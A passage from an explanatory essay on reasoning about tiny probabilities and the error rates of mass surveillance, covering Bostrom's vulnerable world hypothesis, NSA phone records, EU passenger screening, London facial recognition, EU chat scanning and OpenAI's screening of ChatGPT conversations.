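Harms can be overlooked in the same way. Kosonen describes someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person has a negligible chance of being hit, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. In the example of 10 million people, we supposed that one false alarm in 1,000 becomes a $5 million ordeal. Each person's chance of such an ordeal is about one in a million. A government that applied Buffon's cut-off to each person would therefore overlook about ten ordeals.

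It also matters how many people follow the rule. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems that could fire at it. If 50,000 systems each had a one-in-12,000 chance of stopping it, together they would have a 98% chance. But if every operator followed Buffon's rule, nobody would fire. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve as a group, but then whether one of them should fire would depend on the choices that people far away face.

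A more careful version, called tail discounting, ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. A disaster counts if the probability of an outcome at least that bad is above the cut-off. Dividing a pandemic into hours then makes no difference, because the rule adds the probabilities for those hours back together. But Kosonen points out that someone who follows this rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

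For example, suppose the cut-off is one in 10,000 and an official has a safeguard against a disaster. The disaster has a one-in-8,000 chance of happening if a coin lands heads and no chance if it lands tails. Before the toss, its probability is one in 16,000, which is below the cut-off, so the official would give the safeguard away. If the coin lands heads, the probability rises to one in 8,000, which is above the cut-off, and the official would pay to get the safeguard back.

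A cut-off also doesn't eliminate fanaticism, because a chance slightly above it can still outweigh any sure benefit if the stakes are large enough. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that below the cut-off people no longer care how small a risk is or how bad its outcome would be. A government with Buffon's cut-off would have no reason to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of losing a city to a one-in-20,000 chance of losing a continent. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) adds that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored, as in a raffle with a million tickets, one of which has to win.

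### Bad estimates and bad rules

Critics of expected-value arguments often conflate the objection that nobody knows the probabilities well enough with the objection that expected value would be the wrong rule even if everybody knew them exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and unbounded value as separate challenges to the standard theory. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* similarly distinguishes ignoring an objective chance because it is low from ignoring a probability because of the limits of our knowledge.

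We can separate the two complaints by imagining a case where the probability is known. Suppose Pascal could buy one of exactly 10 quadrillion tickets in an honest raffle with a prize of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If he would buy a ticket for 10 livres but refuse the mugger, he objects only to the mugger's probability, whereas if he would refuse both, he objects to the rule. The devil's swaps raise only the objection to the rule, because the devil states every probability exactly.

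Most disputes about real security programmes are of the first kind. If everyone knew how often hijackers would succeed without air marshals, and how many of those hijackings the marshals would stop, they would have little left to argue about except the value of the lives and money at stake. Better evidence can settle such disputes, but it can't settle whether to be reckless or timid about tiny probabilities.

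A cut-off is a poor remedy for bad estimates. An analyst who puts a threat at one in a million may have used a faulty model, and the true figure could be one in 1,000. Under Buffon's rule, the analyst would ignore the threat because of the estimate that is in doubt.

### Precautionary principles

The precautionary principle, used in environmental law, in its strong form requires regulators to act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof that it is likely. Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions have risks too, so the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a government risks a terrorist attack if it doesn't monitor its citizens, but monitoring them risks creating a tool for repression. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear guidance only because people overlook some of the risks.

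Sunstein has proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. Under it, regulators would consider very unlikely catastrophes, include indirect effects such as panic and economic disruption, and sometimes spend more than the expected loss on prevention. They would also have to consider the precaution's cost and any new risks it creates. For a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, they might spend $1.5 billion instead of the expected loss of $1 billion. The one percent doctrine, if it applied to so small a chance, would mean spending $1 trillion. But Sunstein's principle doesn't determine how far spending should exceed the expected loss, and a large enough margin could justify almost any programme.

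When regulators can't estimate probabilities at all, Sunstein thinks it can sometimes be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. This rule usually counts against surveillance. No real programme stops every attack, so the worst outcome with monitoring is a successful attack plus the expense of the programme and the loss of privacy, while the worst outcome without monitoring is only the attack. Advocates of an imperfect programme therefore have to argue that it makes the worst outcome less likely, which requires probabilities.

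### When monitoring could cause a catastrophe

Suppose that monitoring everyone would lower the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by one in a million, but raise the chance of an equally bad outcome, perhaps a permanent worldwide dictatorship, by two in a million. In expected value, monitoring would save the equivalent of 8,000 lives and lose the equivalent of 16,000, so the government should not monitor. If monitoring raised the chance of the second outcome by only 0.5 in a million, it would save the equivalent of 4,000 lives on balance, and the government should monitor.

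Both figures are guesses, and the answer depends only on which is larger. Assuming worse catastrophes doesn't settle this, because it multiplies both sides equally. Mentioning only the disaster that monitoring might prevent can make the case for it seem overwhelming, and mentioning only the dictatorship can do the same for the case against it.

If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is a 42% chance that the second figure is actually smaller than the first. For us to be 95% confident that it is larger, the second guess would have to be more than 200 times the first.

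Expected value still gives an answer, which is not to monitor. But a net loss of 8,000 lives, at about $7 million each, is equivalent to $56 billion, far more than the cost of the computers or the false alarms in the example of 10 million people. So the largest number in the calculation could easily have the wrong sign.

None of the other rules solves this problem. Precaution forbids both options. Under Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs, we would ignore both changes in probability and weigh only the ordinary costs and benefits, while under Monton's we would count both changes. Past abuses of surveillance, such as the FBI's bugging of Martin Luther King's hotel rooms in the 1960s, provide some evidence about the second guess. But spying on a dissident is very different from setting up a permanent dictatorship, so we can't work out the chance of such a dictatorship from how often governments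 spy on dissidents.

Some precautions mostly avoid the dilemma. Checking orders for synthetic DNA might make an engineered pandemic less likely, and it is hard to see how these checks would help a dictator stay in power.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The strongest case for preventive mass surveillance doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology continues to advance, some set of inventions will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing individual crimes and at cooperating with one another. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. The part of his argument that supports surveillance runs roughly as follows:

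1. Some future invention may let individuals or small groups cause such devastation.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it even if it meant their own death.
3. Governments can't reliably prevent the invention or change the motives of everyone who might misuse it.
4. Only policing that stops nearly every attempt in advance, all over the world, would therefore protect civilisation.
5. The danger of building such a system is smaller than the danger it would remove.

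Bostrom supports the first premise by asking what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Before the 1930s nobody knew that nuclear weapons would require materials so difficult to produce, and we may not be as lucky with the next discovery. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Someone who gives it a 10% or 50% chance can take it seriously without fanaticism, and none of the cut-offs would exclude it.

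An example with invented numbers shows why Bostrom wants policing that stops nearly every attempt. Suppose one person in 100 million, or 80 people worldwide, would use the invention, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding in any year if nobody intervenes.

| Share of successful attempts that monitoring would prevent | Chance of devastation within a year | Chance of devastation within ten years |
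|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 99.98% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 55% | 99.97% |
| 99% | 8% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

A programme that prevented nine attempts in ten would be very successful against ordinary terrorism, but here it would only delay the catastrophe by a year or so. The system would also have to cover almost every country. Leaving out places with just 1% of the world's population would add a risk of about 8% a year. The fourth premise therefore requires a far larger risk reduction than any we have used for real security measures. Achieving it would probably mean investigating people on very slight suspicion and accepting an enormous number of false alarms.

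Critics have challenged several of the premises. *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticises researchers on human extinction for treating technological progress as unstoppable. If governments could keep a few dangerous inventions or materials out of reach, the third premise would fail and they would not need to watch everybody. Bostrom agrees that slowing particular technologies could help, but doubts that it would be enough, because many groups in many countries could make the same discovery.

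David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) accepts that civilisation may be vulnerable but suggests another cause. As societies become more complex and their systems more interdependent, a combination of ordinary failures could make them collapse without any attacker. Watching individuals would do little to prevent such a collapse, and a worldwide surveillance network would be one more complex system that could fail.

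The fifth premise is the weakest, and Bostrom doesn't assert it. He acknowledges that building a system that could enable totalitarian rule is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a related risk in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*. He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admitted that these numbers involved guesswork.

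Suppose that a global surveillance system requires a single world government, that totalitarian rule by that government would be as bad as devastation, and that Caplan's figures are right. The system would then have to lower the chance of devastation by about 25 percentage points to be worth building. With the numbers in the table, even monitoring that prevented 99.99% of successful attempts would still leave a 55% chance of devastation over a thousand years, a reduction of 45 points if the hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is 50% likely to be true would therefore expect a reduction of about 22 points and should reject the system, while at 60% the expected reduction is 27 points, which is enough to justify building it.

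## What telephone, passenger and face screening has found

The numbers in the example of 10 million people are invented, but official reports give some real ones for the screening of American telephone records, air passengers in the European Union, and faces on the streets of London.

### American telephone records

From late 2001 the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls. The records listed the two numbers and the date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The agency kept them for five years. In May 2006 a court that sits in secret began authorising the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed after September 11. The public learned of it in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The fullest account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties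 Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose five members saw classified files on the programme.

According to the NSA, its analysts started each search with a number that officials already had reason to link to terrorism, rather than searching the records for suspicious patterns. They then looked at the numbers in contact with it, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. The board calculated that if every number has 75 new contacts, one search reaches 5,625 numbers at the second step and more than 420,000 at the third. The NSA searched for about 300 numbers in 2012, so at that rate the results would cover more than 120 million numbers.

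The real total was presumably lower, because people's contacts overlap. Still, the estimate suggests that a link at the third step is weak evidence. If 400 million phone numbers were in use, the searches would pick out about 30% of them, so the likelihood ratio of such a link would be at most about 3, even if every terrorist were included. Stopping at the second step would pick out about 1.7 million numbers, or 0.4%, and allow a ratio of up to about 230. All five members recommended dropping the third step.

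Analysts passed on only a small part of what they found. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent the FBI and other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers. We can't calculate the PPV without knowing how many of those numbers belonged to people involved in terrorism, and the NSA's count doesn't include the results of the FBI's investigations. The board found one case in seven years in which the programme arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. That case began in 2007, so the three years produced about one new suspect per 2,900 numbers, although some of the other numbers probably belonged to suspects the FBI already knew.

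After the leaks, intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes that their surveillance programmes had contributed to. Twelve involved the telephone records. The board sorted those twelve by what the records had achieved, putting some in more than one category.

| What the records did | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
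| Helped investigators set priorities in urgent cases | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. The NSA was tracking a number in Somalia that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab, and found an indirect link to Moalin's phone. The FBI had investigated Moalin some years earlier and closed the case, but now reopened it. In 2013 a court convicted Moalin and three others of sending money to the group. They were not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found the number anyway, because it already appeared in other open investigations.

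Officials more often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and FBI agents then followed the main plotter, Najibullah Zazi, from Colorado to New York. The telephone records supplied a new number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI had already identified.

Defenders also argued that the programme could have prevented 9/11. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen several times from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't know where the caller was. With a database of all American calls, it could have looked up the number. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for any calls to or from it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, but put neither him nor a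 fellow hijacker on a watchlist. Searching phone records would have been useful in this case, but a targeted request would have worked as well as the database.

Two of the five members disagreed with the majority's low opinion of the programme. Rachel Brand argued that its main benefit was having the records ready for the next large plot, so the lack of successes to date proved little. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the majority undervalued how much it helped investigators rule out false leads. A separate group appointed by President Obama had concluded in December 2013 that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

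In 2015, Congress passed a new version of the law that ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. That version lapsed in March 2020, and Roll Call's *Explaining Section 215, FISA and reauthorization status as the 116th wraps up* (2020) reported that Congress had still not renewed it nine months later.

### Air passengers in the European Union

Since 2018, an EU directive on passenger name records (PNR) has required airlines to send governments the booking details of everyone who flies into or out of the Union. The details include routes, payment methods and baggage. National units compare them with police databases and with patterns that officials associate with crime, such as a longer and more expensive route than an ordinary traveller would choose. Staff must check every match by hand before passing it to the police or another authority. Governments use the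 system to look for drug smugglers, human traffickers and other serious criminals as well as terrorists.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the system's first two years, gives the share of passengers at each stage.

| Year | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Share of flags passed on |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
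| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |

Out of every million passengers in 2019, the software flagged 5,900. Staff dismissed 4,800 of them and passed on 1,100.

The 19% is the share of matches that staff confirmed, not the PPV for terrorism or even for serious crime. Staff may confirm a match because the passenger is the person in the database and not someone with the same name, but the police still have to find out whether that person has done anything. To judge the system, we would need to know how many of the 1,100 the police arrested, how many of those arrests concerned terrorism, and how many they would have made anyway by checking passports. If one passenger in a million were a terrorist and the system caught every one, only one in 1,100 of the people staff passed on would be a terrorist.

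Early figures from Austria suggest that not all countries count confirmed matches the same way. According to epicenter.works, the Austrian unit received 7.6 million records between February and mid-May 2019. It had about 490 hits a day but only 51 confirmed matches in that period, 30 of which led airport staff to intervene. Depending on when the checks began, that is one confirmed match for every 700 to 1,000 hits. The European figure is about one in five, so Austrian officials probably used a much narrower definition of "confirmed".

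To argue that the system is necessary, the Commission relies largely on examples and on assurances from national authorities. In one example, four members of a criminal group were wanted for kidnapping and trying to murder a 17-year-old. A PNR match led to the arrest of one of them on arrival from Asia, and the navigation system in his car led police to the victim's body. In another, a passenger unknown to police fitted a pattern based on earlier smugglers and was carrying 4 kg of heroin. The software also picked out someone who seemed to be travelling to a terrorist training camp, and investigators later confirmed that this person belonged to a violent extremist organisation.

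These cases show that the system sometimes works, including against people who are not on any list, but not how often it works or what downsides it has. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, had argued that the review should rest on solid evidence linking the data governments keep to the purpose of keeping them.

### How the Court of Justice used the error rates

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), decided in June, the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

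The Court accepted that automated checks have a "fairly substantial margin of error", because passengers' booking details are unverified and the software relies on general criteria. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, the judges thought high false-positive rates could undermine such a system's suitability and proportionality. They did not strike it down on those grounds, because staff review every match before anyone acts on it.

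Lawyers in this debate use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong, which was 81% in 2019. The share of harmless passengers who were flagged was about 0.5%. A government and its critics can therefore quote very different rates without either being wrong.

EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, says in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that five out of six people the software flags are wrongly identified, which matches the 2018 figures. EDRi thinks this alone should have shown that the system is unsuitable. But wrong flags matter much less if staff can dismiss them quickly and reliably. That is plausible when two passengers share a name, since a date of birth will usually tell them apart, but much less so when a passenger is flagged for an odd route, because a reviewer has nothing to compare the route with. The Commission's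 figures combine both kinds of flag, so we can't tell how well the review works for odd routes, and the Court's decision depends on it.

On necessity, the Court held that governments may check all passengers on flights into and out of the EU, because leaving some groups out would defeat the purpose of finding unknown suspects and would let criminals avoid the checks. A country may check all flights within the EU only when it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and then only for a limited time and subject to independent review. Otherwise it must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports where there are specific reasons for concern. In effect, the Court allows screening of all flights within the EU only when there is evidence that the base rate is higher than usual.

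The judgment also restricts the system to offences with some objective link to air travel. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, points out that the judges cut the time governments may keep most passengers' data to six months, although the directive plainly says five years. *Court ruling on passenger data*, by Patrick Breyer, a German politician who campaigned against the system, adds that governments may not use opaque machine-learning programs to give passengers risk scores.

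These limits take effect only as each country changes its own laws and software. The European Commission is now evaluating the directive, according to its web page *Passenger name record (PNR)*.

### Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) puts cameras on vans and, in Croydon, on fixed mounts. Software compares each passer-by's face with photographs on a watchlist. When it finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who can look at the two images and stop the person to ask who they are.

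The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the cameras scanned more than three million faces in that period, and about ten scans (0.0003%) produced a false alert. For the calendar year 2025, South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests.

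If every arrest followed a correct alert, at least 99% of alerts were correct. The true share is probably higher, because some correct alerts don't end in an arrest. This PPV is much higher than the others in this subject, mainly for two reasons. Wanted people are far more common than terrorists, since the police arrested about one in every 3,100 people who walked past. The software's task is also easier, because it compares faces with pictures of people the police have already chosen to look for.

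The base rate would matter even for software this good. If only one passer-by in a million was on the list, and the cameras caught 90% of those people with the same false-alert rate, 23% of alerts would be correct. The list would also omit anyone planning an attack whom the police didn't know about.

The same software can look excellent or useless depending on the denominator used. The next table compares the Met's results for the year with those of two other forces, which come from Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* and Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

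| Police force | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Metropolitan Police | Over 3 million | At least 962 | About 10 | 3 | At least 99% |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| British Transport Police | Over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% |

The Met and the British Transport Police had the same rate of false alerts per face, but nearly all of the Met's alerts were right, while the transport police's only alert was wrong. At the Met's arrest rate, the transport police's crowd of 330,000 would have produced about 100 arrests. Their watchlist or crowd must have been very different, or their cameras must have missed many people. Sussex had no false alerts in 180,000 faces, but by the rule of three that is compatible with a rate of up to 17 per million, more than five times the Met's.

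Critics of the Met prefer to divide arrests by faces scanned, which gives three arrests per 10,000 people. That figure measures how many people the police scan for each arrest, but not how often they stop the wrong person. None of these figures includes the wanted people who walked past without an alert, so we don't know the cameras' sensitivity, nor do we know how many of the 962 the police would have caught anyway. The Met has credited the cameras with contributing to London's record-low murder rate, but so many things affect murder rates that a fall in one city is weak evidence for any one cause.

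The denominator also matters in the dispute over bias. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Met's annual report involved black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people about 5% of the time by chance alone. If a quarter were, that would happen only about once in 2,400 times, so even a sample this small can be enough to show an imbalance.

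If black people receive more false alerts, that alone doesn't show why. The software may be worse at telling black people's faces apart. But if a large share of the watchlist photographs are of black people, a black passer-by is also more likely to resemble one of them. Equally accurate software would then still produce more false alerts for black people, and the remedy would be to change how the police compile the list and choose where to park the vans.

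The Metropolitan Police later won a court case over its use of live facial recognition. Its statement on the judgment, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reported more than 2,100 arrests so far using the technology and 12 false alerts in the previous year.

### Why the results differ so much

| | Telephone records | Air passengers | Faces in London |
|---|---|---|---|
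| Looking for | Unknown associates of terrorists | Terrorists and serious criminals | People on a police list |
| Flags that survive checking | Unknown | 19% in 2019 | At least 99% |
| Usual check | An FBI inquiry | Review by staff, then by police | An officer compares two faces |
| Known results | One new suspect, no plots | Individual arrests | 962 arrests in a year |
| Most important missing number | Terrorists among the 2,900 phone numbers | Arrests for each type of crime | Wanted people whom the cameras missed |

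The base rate explains much of the difference, but the cost of checking matters too. Suppose stopping the wrong person on the street costs $50 in officers' time and inconvenience, and arresting a wanted person is worth $1,000. Under the threshold formula, officers should then act on any alert that is at least 5% likely to be right. The Met could therefore tolerate far more false alerts than it has, if these were the only considerations.

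At the $5,000 per false alarm that we assumed for the 10 million people, FBI inquiries into 2,900 phone numbers would cost about $14.5 million. If the only gain was one new suspect, finding that person would have to be worth at least that much. A full inquiry into every number is an extreme assumption, and some numbers probably took an agent only a few minutes. But someone has to look at each number, and a call to a suspect's cousin is hard to classify as innocent or guilty however long one looks, as is a failed polygraph test.

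The people affected also differ in their chance to correct a mistake. Someone an officer stops in the street can show a bank card and walk away. A passenger can at least explain the odd route if asked. People whose calls appeared in an NSA search almost never found out, so they had no such chance.

### What it means that no attack was stopped

The board knew of no attack that the telephone programme had helped disrupt in seven years. How much this counts against the programme depends on what its defenders claim it achieves.

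Suppose they claim only that the programme would stop a fifth of attacks on the scale of 9/11, and that such an attack would otherwise happen once every 60 years. It would then stop one every 300 years on average, and would have a 98% chance of stopping none in seven years. For a useless programme that chance is 100%, and even for one that stopped every attack of this size it is 89%. Brand was therefore right that seven years without a success hardly help us decide whether the programme works.

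If officials instead claimed about one success a year, and were right, the chance of none in seven years would be less than one in 1,000. By the rule of three, the record is hard to reconcile with any rate above about three successes in seven years. The board's findings count against the impression of frequent success given by the list of 54 cases, at least for the twelve that involved telephone records.

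The board also compared the programme with actual attempts. The programme gave no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner at Christmas 2009 or the failed car bombing of Times Square. These cases are better evidence than a run of years without attacks, because each was a chance for the programme to detect a plot, but there are only three. A programme that gave warning of half of all plots would miss three in a row one time in eight. The airliner bomber also boarded in Amsterdam, so American phone records may have contained nothing useful.

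Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. The comparison assumes that the telephone records would reveal the next large plot, which is what the officials needed to show. Nobody knows whether the records would do so, whereas an insurer has to pay after a fire. Deterrence cannot explain the lack of successes, because the programme was secret for all seven years.

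Better evidence could come from events more common than attacks. A database that could expose a hidden terrorist cell should also expose fundraisers, recruiters and people travelling to join militant groups, and there are many more of them. The board found one such case, Moalin's, and even that was doubtful. Investigators could also take plots they already understand and compare what the full database and a targeted request to the phone companies would each have revealed. The board did roughly this for Mihdhar's calls to Yemen and found that one request about one number would have been enough.

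## Scanning private messages and chatbot conversations

Images of child sexual abuse are far more common online than terrorist plots, so automated searches for them produce enough cases to show where the errors come from. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation, which critics call Chat Control, that would let authorities order messaging services to search users' messages for such images.

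Some companies already scan private messages voluntarily. In July 2026, EU governments adopted temporary rules that allow this until April 2028, except on end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, where only the sender and recipient can read a message (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social network Yubo currently scan messages, according to the German journalist Markus Reuter (*Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026).

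The governments and the European Parliament disagree about the permanent rules. The governments dropped compulsory search orders from their version in 2025, as eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* explains, but want companies to remain free to scan. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the online community anoni.net, describes a leaked German diplomatic cable from November. According to the cable, at least nine governments want companies to be able to look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse them. The Parliament wants searches to be approved in advance, target specific users and cover only known images.

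### Known images and new ones

The difference between known and new images matters for privacy, and Vera Wilde of the Charité hospital in Berlin argues that it also determines whether anyone can measure the error rate. She makes this argument in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, published in Internet Policy Review in September 2026.

Scanning for known images relies on a shared list of hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints. Analysts confirm that an image shows abuse, compute its hash and add it to the list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation, has shared more than nine million hashes. Software computes the hash of each image that people send and checks whether it is on the list. Testers can measure the software's errors because they know which images should match. They count the misses among listed images and the false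 matches among harmless ones.

Published evidence on the accuracy of image-matching software is limited. Outside researchers can't use the real database, so they test the software on substitute images. Companies often quote a false-positive rate of one in a trillion, but Wilde points out that nobody has published the method behind it. By the rule of three, a test would need three trillion harmless images without a false match to support that rate. If the figure was calculated rather than measured, even a small chance of a mistake in the calculation would make the expected rate far higher.

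To find new images, companies need a classifier, a program that learns from examples what abuse material tends to look like. Wilde argues that nobody can establish its accuracy in advance, even in principle, because there is no collection of undiscovered images to test it on. Statisticians can use a sample to estimate roughly how much they haven't yet seen, but not what it looks like. I. J. Good published this result in 1953, from work with Alan Turing. The estimate assumes that the images come from an unchanging source, but criminals try to avoid detection.

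This is largely right about sensitivity but goes too far about false positives. Testers could estimate the false-positive rate by running the classifier on a large sample of ordinary photographs and checking what it flags. They would need volunteers, or permission to look at strangers' pictures, but no undiscovered abuse images.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure. Testers can test the classifier on images that police found after it was trained, but images that nobody has found may differ from these. They could also look for misses among the photographs it doesn't flag. If one photograph in a million is new abuse material and the classifier misses a fifth of those, reviewers would have to look at about 15 million unflagged photographs for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

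Wilde also distinguishes what to look for from whom to scan. Scanning only suspects raises the base rate, and therefore the PPV, but it doesn't provide the missing test images. The Commission's proposal sets stricter conditions for the more intrusive searches, yet it requires only that the technology be "sufficiently reliable", whether it looks for known images, new images or grooming. Wilde wants the law to treat known and new images separately and to require a credible testing plan before anyone deploys a classifier for new ones. Such testing would be useful even if it measured only the false positives.

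### What German prosecutors found

Prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia have tested abuse-image classifiers on material that police had already seized from suspects. According to Wilde, the false-positive rate was 5% to 7%, and the images wrongly flagged included pictures of flowers and of babies in nappies. These are research systems, set to miss as little as possible. The next table shows the results of applying the same rates in other settings, using invented base rates and generously assuming that the classifier catches every abuse image.

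| Where the classifier is used | Share of images that show abuse | PPV at a 5% false-positive rate | PPV at 7% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seized devices | 1 in 10 | 69% | 61% |
| Accounts of suspects | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| Everyone's messages | 1 in 1 million | 0.002% | 0.0014% |

A company scanning everyone would need a much stricter threshold, so it would miss more of the images it was looking for.

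The same prosecutors' experience also shows that an alarm can correctly identify an abuse image but implicate an innocent person. In 2024 they declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Someone had hijacked these people's accounts on several social networks and used them to post abuse material. Software correctly detected the material, but the referrals named the account holders, so every alarm was false when counted per person. A perfect hash-matching program would have produced the same false alarms, and a test of its accuracy on images would not have revealed them.

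The thirteen prosecutors who do this work completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025, or more than 1,100 each. Another 2,300 referrals come to about 177 per prosecutor. Recognising hijacked accounts would take each prosecutor about 30 hours a year at ten minutes per referral, or most of the working year at a day per referral. Wilde says only that a prosecutor had to read every referral before dropping it, so we can't tell which estimate is closer. But the unit is already working at capacity, so these referrals take time from other cases.

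### The case for scanning

Supporters of the law emphasize the harm to children. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reported that Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner responsible for the proposal, defended it on these grounds in December 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, says that matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. A coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. In the November negotiations, the Commission's representative argued that legal uncertainty stops some companies from searching on a large scale.

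A hash list can identify only pictures that somebody has already found, and the abuse they show may have ended years ago. Detecting a new picture or a grooming conversation may lead police to a child who is in danger now. A correct alarm of this kind is worth much more, so by the threshold formula it makes sense to tolerate more false alarms. But the Internet Watch Foundation's claim of effectiveness concerns known images and doesn't apply to classifiers for new ones.

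Some of the other evidence is weaker. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish groups had found on TikTok. TikTok is mainly for public videos, so this doesn't show how much a search of private messages would find.

Opponents object mainly to searching people whom nobody suspects. The German Bar Association says that mass surveillance without suspicion doesn't become lawful just because companies do it voluntarily. The association would allow searches of private messages only on a judge's order, against identified suspects and for known images. Breyer (2026) reported on 1 December 2026, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers had signed an open letter urging the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning. Digitale Gesellschaft,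 a German campaign group, says the Commission's assessment of voluntary scanning gives no clear answer on whether the scanning is proportionate. The EU's highest court applied the same test of proportionality to passenger records.

Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the sixth round of negotiations ended in September without agreement on private messages. On 2 December the governments' ambassadors met to consider a mandate for another round on 8 December. Reuter wrote that evening that a deal was far from certain, but did not report the result of the ambassadors' vote. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exempt encrypted messages from scanning. But a document leaked the day before the ambassadors met showed that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning.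 The Bar Association fears that companies could then scan messages on people's phones before encrypting them.

Better data may arrive before the temporary rules expire. Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*, an article on a Swedish campaign site, says that companies that scan must publish the number of hits, error rates and false positives from February 2027, and that the Commission is due to evaluate the rules a year later. The figures will be much more useful if companies state whether they count images or people.

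### How OpenAI looks for planned violence

A company that searches conversations for planned violence has no list of known cases to match them against. Someone who asks a chatbot about a massacre may be writing a novel, studying history, feeling frightened or planning an attack, and may use the same words in each case. Whether the user is a threat may also depend on a decision they haven't made yet.

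OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company screens ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems flag worrying conversations or behaviour. Trained staff then review each flagged conversation in context, looking also for patterns in the user's earlier activity, and can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on. A small number of cases are investigated further under structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and does not require the user to have named a target, a weapon and a time.

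These stages aren't independent, because the reviewers read the same words that set off the software, and a convincing piece of fiction might mislead both. Police can draw on different evidence, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour. A referral is therefore the first chance to check a suspicion against facts from outside the conversation, which is an argument for making more referrals. But the check itself can do serious harm when armed officers carry it out.

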